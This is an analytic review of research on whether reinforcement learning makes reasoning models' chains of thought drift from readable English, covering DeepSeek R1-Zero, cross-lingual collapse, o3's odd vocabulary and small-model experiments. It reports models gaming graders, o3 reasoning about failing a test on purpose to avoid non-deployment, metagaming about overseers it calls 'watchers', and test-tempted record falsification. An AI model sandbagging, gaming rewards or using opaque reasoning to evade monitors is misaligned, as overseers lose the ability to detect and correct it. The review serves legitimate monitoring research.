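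Later models can also learn from an earlier model's reasoning. DeepSeek used its larger reasoning model to teach several smaller ones, and a developer with a large store of English reasoning can easily start the next model in English. However, this tends to preserve whatever style is already in the store. If one generation's reasoning has drifted a little, a model trained on it starts from the drifted style. This is like replacing the reference model during training, except that it happens from one product to the next.

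These shared benefits hold a model to English only if they affect its training. A reward based on the final answer doesn't count what a monitor or a user loses when the reasoning becomes unreadable. This resembles Farrell and Saloner's excess momentum, with readers as the stranded users. Training may move a model to unreadable reasoning for a ten-point gain even if its developers would gladly give up that gain to keep the reasoning readable. They have to put that preference into the reward, the training data or the choice of which model to release.

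A converter could weaken even that incentive. If a model can reason in private shorthand and then write a clear summary, most users will be satisfied, just as most device owners were satisfied when network address translation let their devices share one old-format internet address. The summary isn't enough for monitoring, because it might leave out the step the monitor is meant to detect.

If this comparison is right, a model would leave ordinary language gradually, starting with tasks where its English reasoning keeps failing and no part of the reward depends on a reader understanding it. Where English attempts already succeed fairly often, RLVR can make them more reliable, and the model has little to gain from another language.

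## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the pull towards the dominant training language

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, an early public test of applying RLVR directly to a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. The model became far better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, to reason more readably. Other researchers have since measured how RLVR changes the language a model reasons in, and what is lost by changing it back.

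### Reinforcement learning without examples

Developers usually fine-tuned a base model on examples of good reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. It gave its base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, all in Chinese or English, and told it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and using the tags.

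DeepSeek had also tried grading the reasoning step by step. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the first version of DeepSeek's paper, the company gave this up because it was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. DeepSeek also found that models learned to exploit the grader.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training but frequent after about 8,000 steps. The model used it as people do, to stop and reconsider, so this change in vocabulary did not make the reasoning harder to follow.

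The base model's pretraining data probably contained a lot of written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows what RLVR does to a model that has already learned how people and other models explain their work.

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's reasoning as having "poor readability" and said that it occasionally combined English and Chinese in one answer. It suggested that the model combined them because its pretraining data was mostly in those two languages. The result is mixed evidence for lock-in. After more than 10,000 training steps, with a weak KL penalty and no reward for clarity, the model still reasoned in human languages, but not in a form that DeepSeek wanted to show its users.

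### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

Before starting reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning, a step it had skipped for R1-Zero. To make the examples, it generated reasoning with R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable attempts, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a conversational style. A language model used their versions as a guide to rewrite more, and people checked the results. To remove any remaining language mixing, DeepSeek had another of its models translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

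DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial, because users like reasoning that resembles a person's thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", so it knew it might be giving up some of that potential.

The other remedy was a language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek added to the reward for the answer:

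language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the target language is English and a model writes a fifth of its words in Chinese, its language reward is 0.8 instead of 1. Mixing languages therefore increases the total reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. This loss of reward is a much stronger deterrent than the weak KL penalty in the same run.

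However, the reward only counts words in the target language. In the pencil example from the first section, "lantern 408 vessel vessel 38 under 370" would get full marks because every word in it is English. A language-consistency reward can stop a model from switching languages, but it doesn't stop English words from taking on private meanings.

DeepSeek reported that the language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance, but it measured this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's training data, not on R1 itself. During reinforcement learning, the small model's language consistency declined steadily without the reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

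The scores at each stage of R1's training suggest that the fine-tuning was more disruptive at first.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After RLVR with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

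DeepSeek attributes the early drop to the small number of examples. R1 eventually overtook R1-Zero on AIME and was well ahead in coding, but it still trailed on the Chinese olympiad questions and on graduate-level science. It's unclear how much of that gap comes from making R1's reasoning readable, because R1 was also trained on about 800,000 further examples, including writing and general questions.

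*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model later than R1 that matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests after DeepSeek increased its computing budget. The model usually needed more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce work of the same quality, which DeepSeek listed as a weakness. DeepSeek therefore has a reason to shorten its models' reasoning, and this could encourage them to use shorthand.

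DeepSeek (2026) released its V4 models in April 2026. DeepSeek trains separate expert models in different subjects, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to match the experts' predictions on text that the single model generates. Like R1, V4 combines training on examples with reinforcement learning, and any unusual patterns in an expert's output could pass to the final model.

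### When reasoning switches to English

DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of a bilingual training set. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) separates the two more carefully. The researchers translated the GSM8K arithmetic problems into five languages and used them to train three small models with GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero. The reward depended on the answer and not on the language of the reasoning. The table gives the share of words still in the language of the question after training, followed by the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

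| Language of the questions | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3%, +34.3 | 94.1%, +7.4 | 92.9%, +1.3 |
| Japanese | 2.3%, +45.4 | 96.4%, +6.6 | 95.8%, +7.5 |
| Korean | 14.3%, +39.9 | 82.4%, +14.5 | 94.3%, +3.5 |
| Thai | 1.4%, +27.2 | 84.1%, +16.3 | 8.3%, +31.7 |
| Ukrainian | 0.3%, +37.8 | 0.3%, +17.1 | 99.3%, +4.9 |

In seven of the 15 cases, the model almost entirely abandoned the language of the question for English. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. Accuracy rose by an average of 33 points in those seven cases and 8 points in the other eight. OLMo, whose pretraining was mostly in English, accounts for much of the difference because it started out very poor in the other languages.

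Llama switched abruptly from Ukrainian to English. Between about 100 and 250 training steps, the share of Ukrainian words fell sharply and accuracy jumped. About 16% of the words in the model's attempts were English before training, and attempts in English succeeded more often. GRPO therefore reinforced English, making it more likely with each round.

The researchers relate the collapse to how much text exists in each language, with Thai and Ukrainian most at risk. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama kept Thai and lost Ukrainian, while Qwen did the reverse. The two models may have had different amounts of practice in each language. Chance may also have mattered, as in Arthur's model, because a few early successes in English make further English attempts more likely. Repeating the runs with different random samples would help distinguish these explanations.

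Harder problems can also trigger the switch. After 2,000 steps of RLVR on Korean GSM8K alone, Qwen still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added more difficult problems, the Korean share fell to 14.5% on GSM8K and to 2.1% on a harder test, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. They also used supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same mix of problems. The resulting model wrote about 95% of its words in Korean on the harder test but solved only 30.9% of the problems.

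The models seem to have gained access to skills they already had in English. Before training, a larger, 7-billion-parameter OLMo solved 35.8% of the problems in English but not in Chinese. After training on Chinese questions, that figure fell to 9.9%, and almost all its reasoning was in English. This resembles behaviour sharpening, in which a model uses an existing ability in more situations. Greater size doesn't always lead to collapse, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama kept over 90% of its words in Chinese or Korean.

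The researchers tried to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian by rewarding Ukrainian words, giving a bonus to attempts mostly in Ukrainian, or discarding attempts mostly in English. These measures kept 82% to 88% of the words in Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 62% to 64%, compared with 70.9% when the model was free to switch languages. Accuracy was about 54% before training, so the restrictions eliminated roughly half of the improvement.

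Making the model's training attempts less random worked about as well. With a slightly lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens, 81% of the words stayed in Ukrainian and accuracy reached 65.6%. This fits the idea of an exploration barrier, since the model tried English less often.

Cross-lingual collapse is good evidence of a pull from pretraining. The reward treated all languages alike and the questions were in Ukrainian or Thai, but several models still went back to English, the language they had been trained on most. This isn't evidence of lock-in in the strict sense, because English was the better medium for these models.

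The speed of the switch also shows that a model's current language does little to prevent it from switching once another language earns more reward. Here the other language was English, which the model had seen extensively in pretraining. It would have had no such training in a private dialect, so a model might take much longer to adopt one, or never do so.

### What it costs to reason in another language

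A user who reads only French can't check reasoning in English without help. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, would reason in a requested language on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. On AIME questions, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs used the requested language only 46% of the time. It nearly always reasoned in English when asked for French, and usually reasoned in Chinese when asked for Japanese.

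The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language saying it would think in that language. The model complied 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On easier arithmetic problems, the same change raised accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Reasoning in a less familiar language seems to lower this model's accuracy most on difficult problems, where switching to English during RLVR would also improve accuracy most.

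Such a drop in performance may come from a lack of practice, in which case enough good training data should remove it. *Think Natively* (2025) proposes one reward for staying in the right language and another for matching the model's English reasoning. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) translated over 2.5 million examples of reasoning from English into each of German, French, Italian and Spanish. They fine-tuned two small models on one language at a time, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for both correct answers and the right language.

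Before this training, both models reasoned only in English, even about questions in other languages. Afterwards, they always reasoned in the new language. The table gives their average scores on six tests before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

| New reasoning language | SmolLM3 (3B) | OpenThinker3 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 → 55.8 → 63.7 | 59.9 → 42.6 → 60.7 |
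| Italian | 64.9 → 64.6 → 70.2 | 63.3 → 44.2 → 64.7 |
| French | 64.5 → 60.9 → 61.8 | 67.9 → 45.4 → 58.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 → 62.5 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 51.7 → 57.6 |

Both models ended above their original average scores in German and Italian, in some cases only slightly, and below them in French and Spanish. Gurgurov and colleagues write that reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss in French and Spanish, but in Spanish the larger model regained only about 6 of the 18 points it had lost. The larger model did worse on the mathematics and science tests than on average, finishing 3 to 4 points below its original score in German and Italian, 15 below in French and 21 below in Spanish.

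The comparison with the original models also favors the new languages, because the original models had no additional training. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 on the English version of the data, its average score on English tests rose from 74.3 to 77.0. A model that kept reasoning in English and received both stages of training might have stayed ahead even in German.

Even so, *ReasonXL* shows that a developer can move a model to another language and recover much or all of the early loss. This was possible because the researchers translated millions of English examples into the new language. Nobody could produce examples in a private dialect this way unless the dialect already existed and someone could translate into it.

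### Mixed languages and readable reasoning

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studies when models combine languages and whether it helps them. The researchers gave R1 and other reasoning models logic puzzles in six languages. In these puzzles, some characters always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out which are which. The researchers identified the language of each line of reasoning and measured the mixture by its entropy, which is zero when every line is in the same language.

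When the question was in English or Chinese, the models mostly stuck to that language. They mixed languages more when the question was in another language, and generally more as the number of characters rose from two to eight. In a separate set of exam questions, entropy for one R1-based model rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.39 in college mathematics. Some of that increase may come from lines of mostly symbols, whose language is hard to identify. The final answers usually stayed in the language of the question.

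To test whether the choice of language matters, Wang and colleagues blocked all tokens outside a chosen script. When three R1-based models had to use Latin script to reason about Hindi questions, their accuracy rose by 44% to 115%. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions also rose when the models reasoned in Latin or Chinese script. It fell on English and French questions when they reasoned in Chinese script, and on Chinese questions when they reasoned in Latin script.

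The models benefited from a familiar script, but allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of logic puzzles by Xie and colleagues, in which answers that didn't mix languages were more accurate. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance, which suggests that mixing may help, but any extra reward can make training less focused on correct answers. There is little evidence so far that a mixture of languages is a better medium for reasoning than a single well-practised one.

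The models' internal activity showed a similar tendency. Wang and colleagues took the vectors from the middle layers of a model working on Hindi puzzles and converted them into tokens, as the model does with its final layer. Most of these tokens were in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its written reasoning.

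So pretraining pulls a model towards tokens it has used successfully before, whether or not the user can read them. If the model was trained mainly on English, an English speaker can read those tokens. But RLVR may make the model's reasoning unreadable to a Ukrainian user while making it easier for an English-speaking developer to read. A developer who wants reasoning in the user's language has to train for it and may have to accept some loss of accuracy.

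Mixing languages is also weak evidence that reasoning has become opaque. Bilingual people often switch languages mid-conversation, and Wang and colleagues describe this code-switching as natural. In one of their examples, a model counts the numbers up to 100 divisible by 3, 4 and 5. It works out in English that they must be multiples of 60, writes in Chinese that the next multiple, 120, is too large, and gives the answer in English. A reader who knows both languages can follow every step, and anyone else can use a translator.

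Chinese words in the reasoning are easy to translate because they keep their usual meanings. The poor readability DeepSeek reported is potentially more serious than the language mixing it reported, because if a model uses ordinary words in its own sense, a translator will reproduce the words and miss the meaning. Other researchers have since tried to score how illegible the reasoning of R1 models is.

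## OpenAI's o3 and the dispute over whether unreadable reasoning is the default

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is the best-documented case of a leading model whose chain of thought became hard to read. It wrote mostly in English words, but it used some of them thousands of times more often than people do, gave others new meanings, and sometimes repeated a handful of them in long loops. Researchers disagree about whether this was peculiar to OpenAI's training or whether most models would drift in a similar way if their developers didn't prevent it.

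### What o3's reasoning looked like

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published many of o3's chains of thought in a paper on scheming, where a model pursues a goal while hiding it from its developers. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes phrases from them, such as "synergy customizing illusions", and lists some meanings that readers have worked out. "Watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage, and "cunning" means getting around a constraint. "Overshadows" and "illusions" seem to change meaning with the context, and some combinations make no sense to anyone.

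To measure the habit, the researchers compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more common in the reasoning. At that ratio, a word that appears once in ten million words of web text would appear about six times in every thousand words of reasoning. o3 used the odd words more often when answering graduate-level science questions than in the tests for scheming, so it probably wasn't using them to hide misbehaviour.

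Odd words also appear in reasoning that a patient reader can follow. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an online discussion of a later study by the same two organisations, includes a passage from a test in which a high score would stop the developers from deploying the model. An early version of o3 argues that the testers couldn't tell a clever model that fails on purpose from an incompetent one. It then writes "But overshadow parted illusions" and continues the argument, which reads just as well without those words. However, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who worked on both studies, warns that such reasoning often fits several incompatible explanations of the model's behaviour.

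Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave o3 and DeepSeek's R1 the same chemistry question. R1 wrote ordinary sentences, such as "Perhaps I misread the name." o3 began with recognisable chemistry but was soon writing "But vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade."

nostalgebraist also asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of its own favourite words. It tried taking first letters, counting letters and shifting the alphabet, then repeated the words over and over without ever connecting them to its own habit. This suggests that o3 had no definition of these words that it could state. Schoen replies that it tells us little about whether the words help o3 reason. People, too, follow rules of grammar that they can't explain.

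### Before and after safety training

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to solve problems, then gave it safety training. In a March 2026 study on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved during the first stage. They were studying "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task, beyond what the task describes.

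Early in this stage, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". It later used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to a grader or overseer outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice the change, because these words don't look strange the way "illusions" does. A monitoring program that searches for "grader" would miss a plan to satisfy the "aggregator", and a human reader might think a "scoreboard" was part of the game in the test.

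"Redwood" is another example. METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes detected that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests they focused on, the model they studied mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

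All of this happened before any safety training, so the study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model's words mean. The long loops seem to have a different origin. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that repetition like "disclaim disclaim illusions" was less frequent before alignment training than in the final o3. Schoen says the safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the text of the reasoning. He now thinks this fine-tuning caused most of the loops, which he had not expected.

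The best-known samples of o3's reasoning are therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does to language. The change in the meaning of "scoreboard" is better evidence, though less dramatic. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version of o3 that skipped only the fine-tuning, so something else may have caused the loops.

Safety training can also affect what a model writes down. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts late in the first stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI is still trying to find out whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has just stopped writing down its metagaming.

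### Jose's comparison and the faulty server

If unreadable reasoning is the default, other companies' models should show it too. Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to find this. In one experiment, DeepSeek's R1 made three attempts at each of 100 graduate-level science questions, without the usual answer choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text. R1 averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero, also from DeepSeek, averaged 4.59. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's outputs averaged about 3.3.

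The R1 result turned out to depend on which company was running the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it, and a badly configured server can make a model produce nearly random strings of words. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the experiment with Jose's code but a different company's server.

| | Jose's server (Targon) | nostalgebraist's server (Novita) |
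|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the new server, no attempt scored above 5. In Jose's data, 60 attempts scored 7 or more, and 42 of those were wrong. On the questions where Jose's runs had been least readable, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on the original server and 48% on the new one. The questions were hard on both servers, but the 30-point gap suggests that the original setup was impairing the model.

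Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence doesn't support some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had inflated some scores by treating readable but difficult reasoning as illegible. The QwQ results may depend less on the server, though Jose isn't confident of that. R1-Zero's score is worth checking in the same way before anyone treats it as a measure of the poor readability DeepSeek reported.

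The paper also examined whether models use their unreadable passages, and Jose still thinks they do. One test is to remove the passages and see whether accuracy falls. But Jose had noted before publication that removing a model's usual words puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could lower its accuracy even if the words meant nothing. In another test, Jose sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy, though on many individual questions the more readable attempts were noticeably more or less accurate.

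An unreadable passage might be more useful to a model than writing nothing, but no more useful than plain English. Jose finds it worrying enough that such a passage might help at all, because a model could then use text that its overseers can't follow. The comparison with English matters more for lock-in, because a model has a lasting reason to leave English only if the alternative works better.

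### Meta's gibberish and OpenAI's foreign words

*CWM* (2025) introduces Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter open model for programming. It reports that gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. Gibberish can then increase again when some attempts containing it succeed, especially on long software tasks.

This can happen because, on the software tasks, an attempt earned the full reward of 1 if the model's code changes passed all the hidden tests, whatever it had written along the way. A failed attempt earned 0 if its changes were similar enough to the known solution, and −1 otherwise. If one rambling attempt passes while the others fail, training reinforces the rambling along with the working code. This confirms that RLVR can reinforce gibberish, but it doesn't show how common the gibberish became.

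OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report for a programming model from early 2026, describes another change. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 and 0.016% for GPT-5, a 34-fold increase over GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, so translation could help with many of them. They were also more common when the reasoning had degenerated into loops, where translation would help much less.

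### Is o3 an outlier?

nostalgebraist and another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, think o3 tells us little about models in general. nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many model families, including Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, and found nothing as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had much more reinforcement learning. If o3's language were the natural result of training a model to get right answers, it would be surprising that none of the other companies had arrived at it by accident. Emmons and colleagues' high legibility scores for five reasoning models, described in the first section, also fit this view.

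According to 1a3orn, whether a model's reasoning stays readable depends on the details of training, above all on how the model reasons when reinforcement learning begins. A model that starts with clear reasoning tends to keep it, while a poor starting point or badly designed training can make the reasoning messy. 1a3orn expects OpenAI to drop o3's odd language eventually because the company gains nothing from it.

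Schoen thinks that meanings drift by default unless developers prevent it. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug* introduces him with a colleague's claim that he has probably read more raw chain of thought than anyone else. He compares o3's reasoning before safety training to hurried notes on a phone, in a shorthand that has evolved until only its owner can read it. He doesn't expect models to invent a language from nothing. He thinks developers could probably prevent much of the drift without a large loss of performance, but doubts that they will be disciplined enough.

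Schoen argues that readable reasoning from other companies' models isn't strong evidence against drift, because those companies may have trained their models to write readably. DeepSeek did so with R1, after finding R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read. nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory hard to test. If unreadable reasoning counts as evidence for drift, and readable reasoning is explained by assuming that developers intervened, no model could count against the theory.

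This is a fair objection when nobody knows how a company trained its model. Gemini shows that a model can perform well with readable reasoning, but not whether its reasoning would have been readable without any pressure to write clearly. The objection is weaker against the o3 study, which followed one model through training and found that the meanings of particular words changed.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. 1a3orn says that calling a grader "watchers" is ordinary jargon, not a new language. Schoen agrees that it isn't a new language, but thinks that enough new jargon could still prevent a monitor from noticing misbehaviour. Both can be right, because a reader may follow 95% of a chain of thought and still miss the one word that shows the model is planning around its overseer.

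### What Claude's readable reasoning can show

Anthropic's Claude models are the most disputed example, because they reason in unusually clear English. According to nostalgebraist's summary of Anthropic's statements, the company directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning text of its earlier models during reinforcement learning, but stopped doing so on purpose with Claude 4.5. The newer models still learned from earlier models' reasoning during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

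nostalgebraist argues that if reinforcement learning always makes reasoning unreadable unless developers penalise it, reasoning should have become less clear once Anthropic removed the direct pressure. It did not. This would support the view that a good starting point is enough.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic hadn't fully removed the training pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error, which Redwood Research cites from the Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026), affected far fewer attempts, mostly near the end of training.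 The third incident was a miscommunication that affected Opus 4.

Even a small amount of exposure could matter if nothing else favors readable or unreadable reasoning. Suppose a grader that can see the reasoning takes 0.1 off the reward when it is unreadable. With 8% of the reasoning exposed, the average penalty is 0.008. This would discourage an unreadable style that has no benefit and offset one that raises the success rate by up to 0.8 percentage points, but it would do little to stop one that raises it by ten points.

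Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the graders penalised unclear reasoning. nostalgebraist says the graders had no instructions about how to treat it, and points out that OpenAI's fine-tuning of o3's reasoning seems to have made it less readable. Schoen replies that fine-tuning on examples and rewarding the reasoning directly are different kinds of pressure, so the effect of one doesn't predict the effect of the other.

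He also cites a guess by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, because of the accidents and the reuse of earlier reasoning, every Claude model has had significant training on its chain of thought. If that's right, we can't infer from Claude what happens by default. Claude does show that a company can build highly capable models that reason in clear English, which is evidence against the idea that models need a private language to perform well.

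### How one model's style reaches the next

1a3orn suspects that OpenAI saved time by training its GPT-5 models on reasoning from o3. If so, odd words in GPT-5's reasoning would be a habit inherited from o3, not evidence that reinforcement learning had produced the same habit twice. 1a3orn therefore counts o3 and the GPT-5 family as one piece of evidence. OpenAI has not confirmed that it trained GPT-5 this way.

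Meta's *CWM* paper describes such reuse. Meta used reinforcement learning to train an early version of the model on software tasks, collected its best attempts, and fine-tuned the original model on them. It did this three times, and the share of problems the fine-tuned model solved on the first attempt rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. Meta selected, for example, long attempts that passed every hidden test and made no errors with tools. Such a filter removes a lot of bad work, but it leaves in any strange words that appear in successful attempts.

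Reuse on this scale tends to preserve the existing style, which may be clear English at one company and o3's dialect at another.

Developers can also keep odd language from carrying over into the next round of training by removing unreadable examples first. This would be difficult if nearly every example contained some odd language. Replacing the word "overshadow" is easy, but a filter may not detect that "scoreboard" has changed its meaning.

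### Shorthand, habit or drift

o3's language has at least three possible explanations, which have different implications for lock-in. The words may be an efficient shorthand that lets the model do more with fewer tokens. They may be a useless habit that training reinforced because it happened to accompany good reasoning. Or they may have drifted because nothing constrained them. 1a3orn has suggested other explanations, including that a burst of nonsense helps a model abandon a failing approach.

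Andresen argues for drift by comparing models with people. Human languages change slowly because listeners have to understand speakers, yet Old English became unreadable to English speakers within about a thousand years. A chain of thought has no listener except the model that writes it. 1a3orn doubts that this matters so much, because people's private thoughts also have no listener and still mostly use ordinary words.

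Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, a useless word can spread by chance. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question, eight of which succeed, and four attempts picked at random contain the word "vantage". The chance that two of these four are successes and two are failures is

C(8,2) × C(8,2) / C(16,4) = 784 / 1,820, or about 43%.

In the other 57% of cases, "vantage" is more common among either the successes or the failures, so training makes it slightly more or less likely. The two directions are equally probable, so the effects cancel out on average, but in any particular run they can accumulate as drift, much like the effects of the random order of adopters in Arthur's model. The word can also become a useless habit. If the model tends to write "vantage" just after a good idea, the word will be more common in successful attempts, and training will make it more likely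 even though it contributes nothing.

| | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Efficient shorthand | Plain English needs more tokens or solves fewer problems, so competing developers end up with similar shorthand |
| Useless habit | The odd words are more common in successful attempts, but a model retrained without them does just as well |
| Unconstrained drift | Meanings change without improving results, separate runs change in different ways, and slight pressure towards English prevents it |

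The evidence that unreadable reasoning is efficient shorthand is the weakest. 1a3orn tested this by giving DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers penalised long reasoning, puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model's writing became clipped as it went on, and it abbreviated the names. But "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took only 89 with the full words restored.

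1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating human notes, which save keystrokes rather than tokens. Some of its Chinese supports this. In one case a model replaced a character in a common phrase with a wrong one that sounds the same. A person typing Chinese by sound could easily make this mistake, but a language model doesn't type. So some reasoning that looks like a new dialect comes from an informal part of the pretraining data. This is a small test of one model, and dropping words such as "the" and "is" does save tokens, so the result doesn't rule out useful compression elsewhere.

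The best argument against the idea that o3's unreadable reasoning is efficient shorthand is that later models from other companies outperform it without writing this way. In the record-falsifying test, the length of o3's reasoning also stayed about the same during the first stage of training, even as metagaming became more common. If the vocabulary had evolved to save tokens, the reasoning would probably have become shorter, although the model could have been doing more with each token.

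The loops are most plausibly a useless habit. Writing the same 14 words 14 times, as o3 did in nostalgebraist's experiment, is at best a very inefficient way to compute anything. Schoen agrees that exact repetitions probably serve no purpose, but not that every odd word is useless. "Watchers" and "Redwood" appear in sentences where they refer to something, and deleting them would remove part of the argument.

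Unconstrained drift explains these words better. They gained new meanings gradually during training, and nothing in the evidence suggests that "scoreboard" works better than "grader". It also explains why other companies' models could remain readable under fairly light pressure. We can't yet tell how much pressure those models received, or whether o3 would have drifted in the same direction if OpenAI had trained it again.

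Evidence from later OpenAI models is mixed and hard to reconcile with a steady trend toward or away from plain English. Andresen writes that reasoning became steadily more legible from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and suspects that the correction was deliberate. Two chains of thought that OpenAI published from GPT-5.2 contain none of o3's odd words, but the samples METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still include "marinade" and "illusions". GPT-5.3-Codex then used far more non-Latin script than its predecessors.

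If drift is the main explanation, o3 is a counterexample to the strongest version of lock-in. The argument in the first section relied on the assumption that leaving ordinary language would make a model perform worse at first. Giving "scoreboard" a second meaning seems not to hurt performance, since the same weights produce and interpret the word. Pretraining kept most of o3's vocabulary and grammar recognisable but did not prevent meanings from changing.

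The same evidence is more encouraging about the long run. If o3's dialect is no better than English, developers give up little by preventing it, and choosing between the two is like choosing which side of the road to drive on. To find out whether models drift from English by default, a developer could train several copies of one model from the same starting point, without applying any reward or fine-tuning to the text of their reasoning, and compare the language each copy ends up using. That would be expensive at the scale of o3, but researchers can run similar experiments on small models.

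## Experiments and proofs on language drift in small models

Sullivan and Koller, of Saarland University, published such an experiment in October 2026. They trained several copies of three small models with RLVR, without rewarding the wording of the reasoning, and compared them with copies trained by supervised fine-tuning. They also proved three theorems about language drift and concluded that developers can't limit drift without giving up some performance. The theorems are valid, but they concern a quantity that measures readability poorly. The experiment is more informative, although the drift it found was mild.

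Earlier studies had found drift in systems that learn to communicate. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simple agents with no initial language invented codes from abstract symbols. They also cite a 2020 study by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman in which the meanings of words shifted as language models played a game of referring to things. In both studies, the reward depended on the agents understanding each other. RLVR doesn't require this, so it was less clear whether it alone could change a model's language.

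### Measuring distance from human language

Language drift can be mild. One of Sullivan and Koller's examples is the clipped style in which Anthropic's Claude models write to users. An online translator rewrites "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" as "Only owners can merge".

For the proofs, they imagine a fixed probability distribution over everything a person might write in response to a prompt, including both the reasoning and the final answer. A model's drift is the KL divergence from this human distribution to the model's own, averaged over prompts:

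drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model text)

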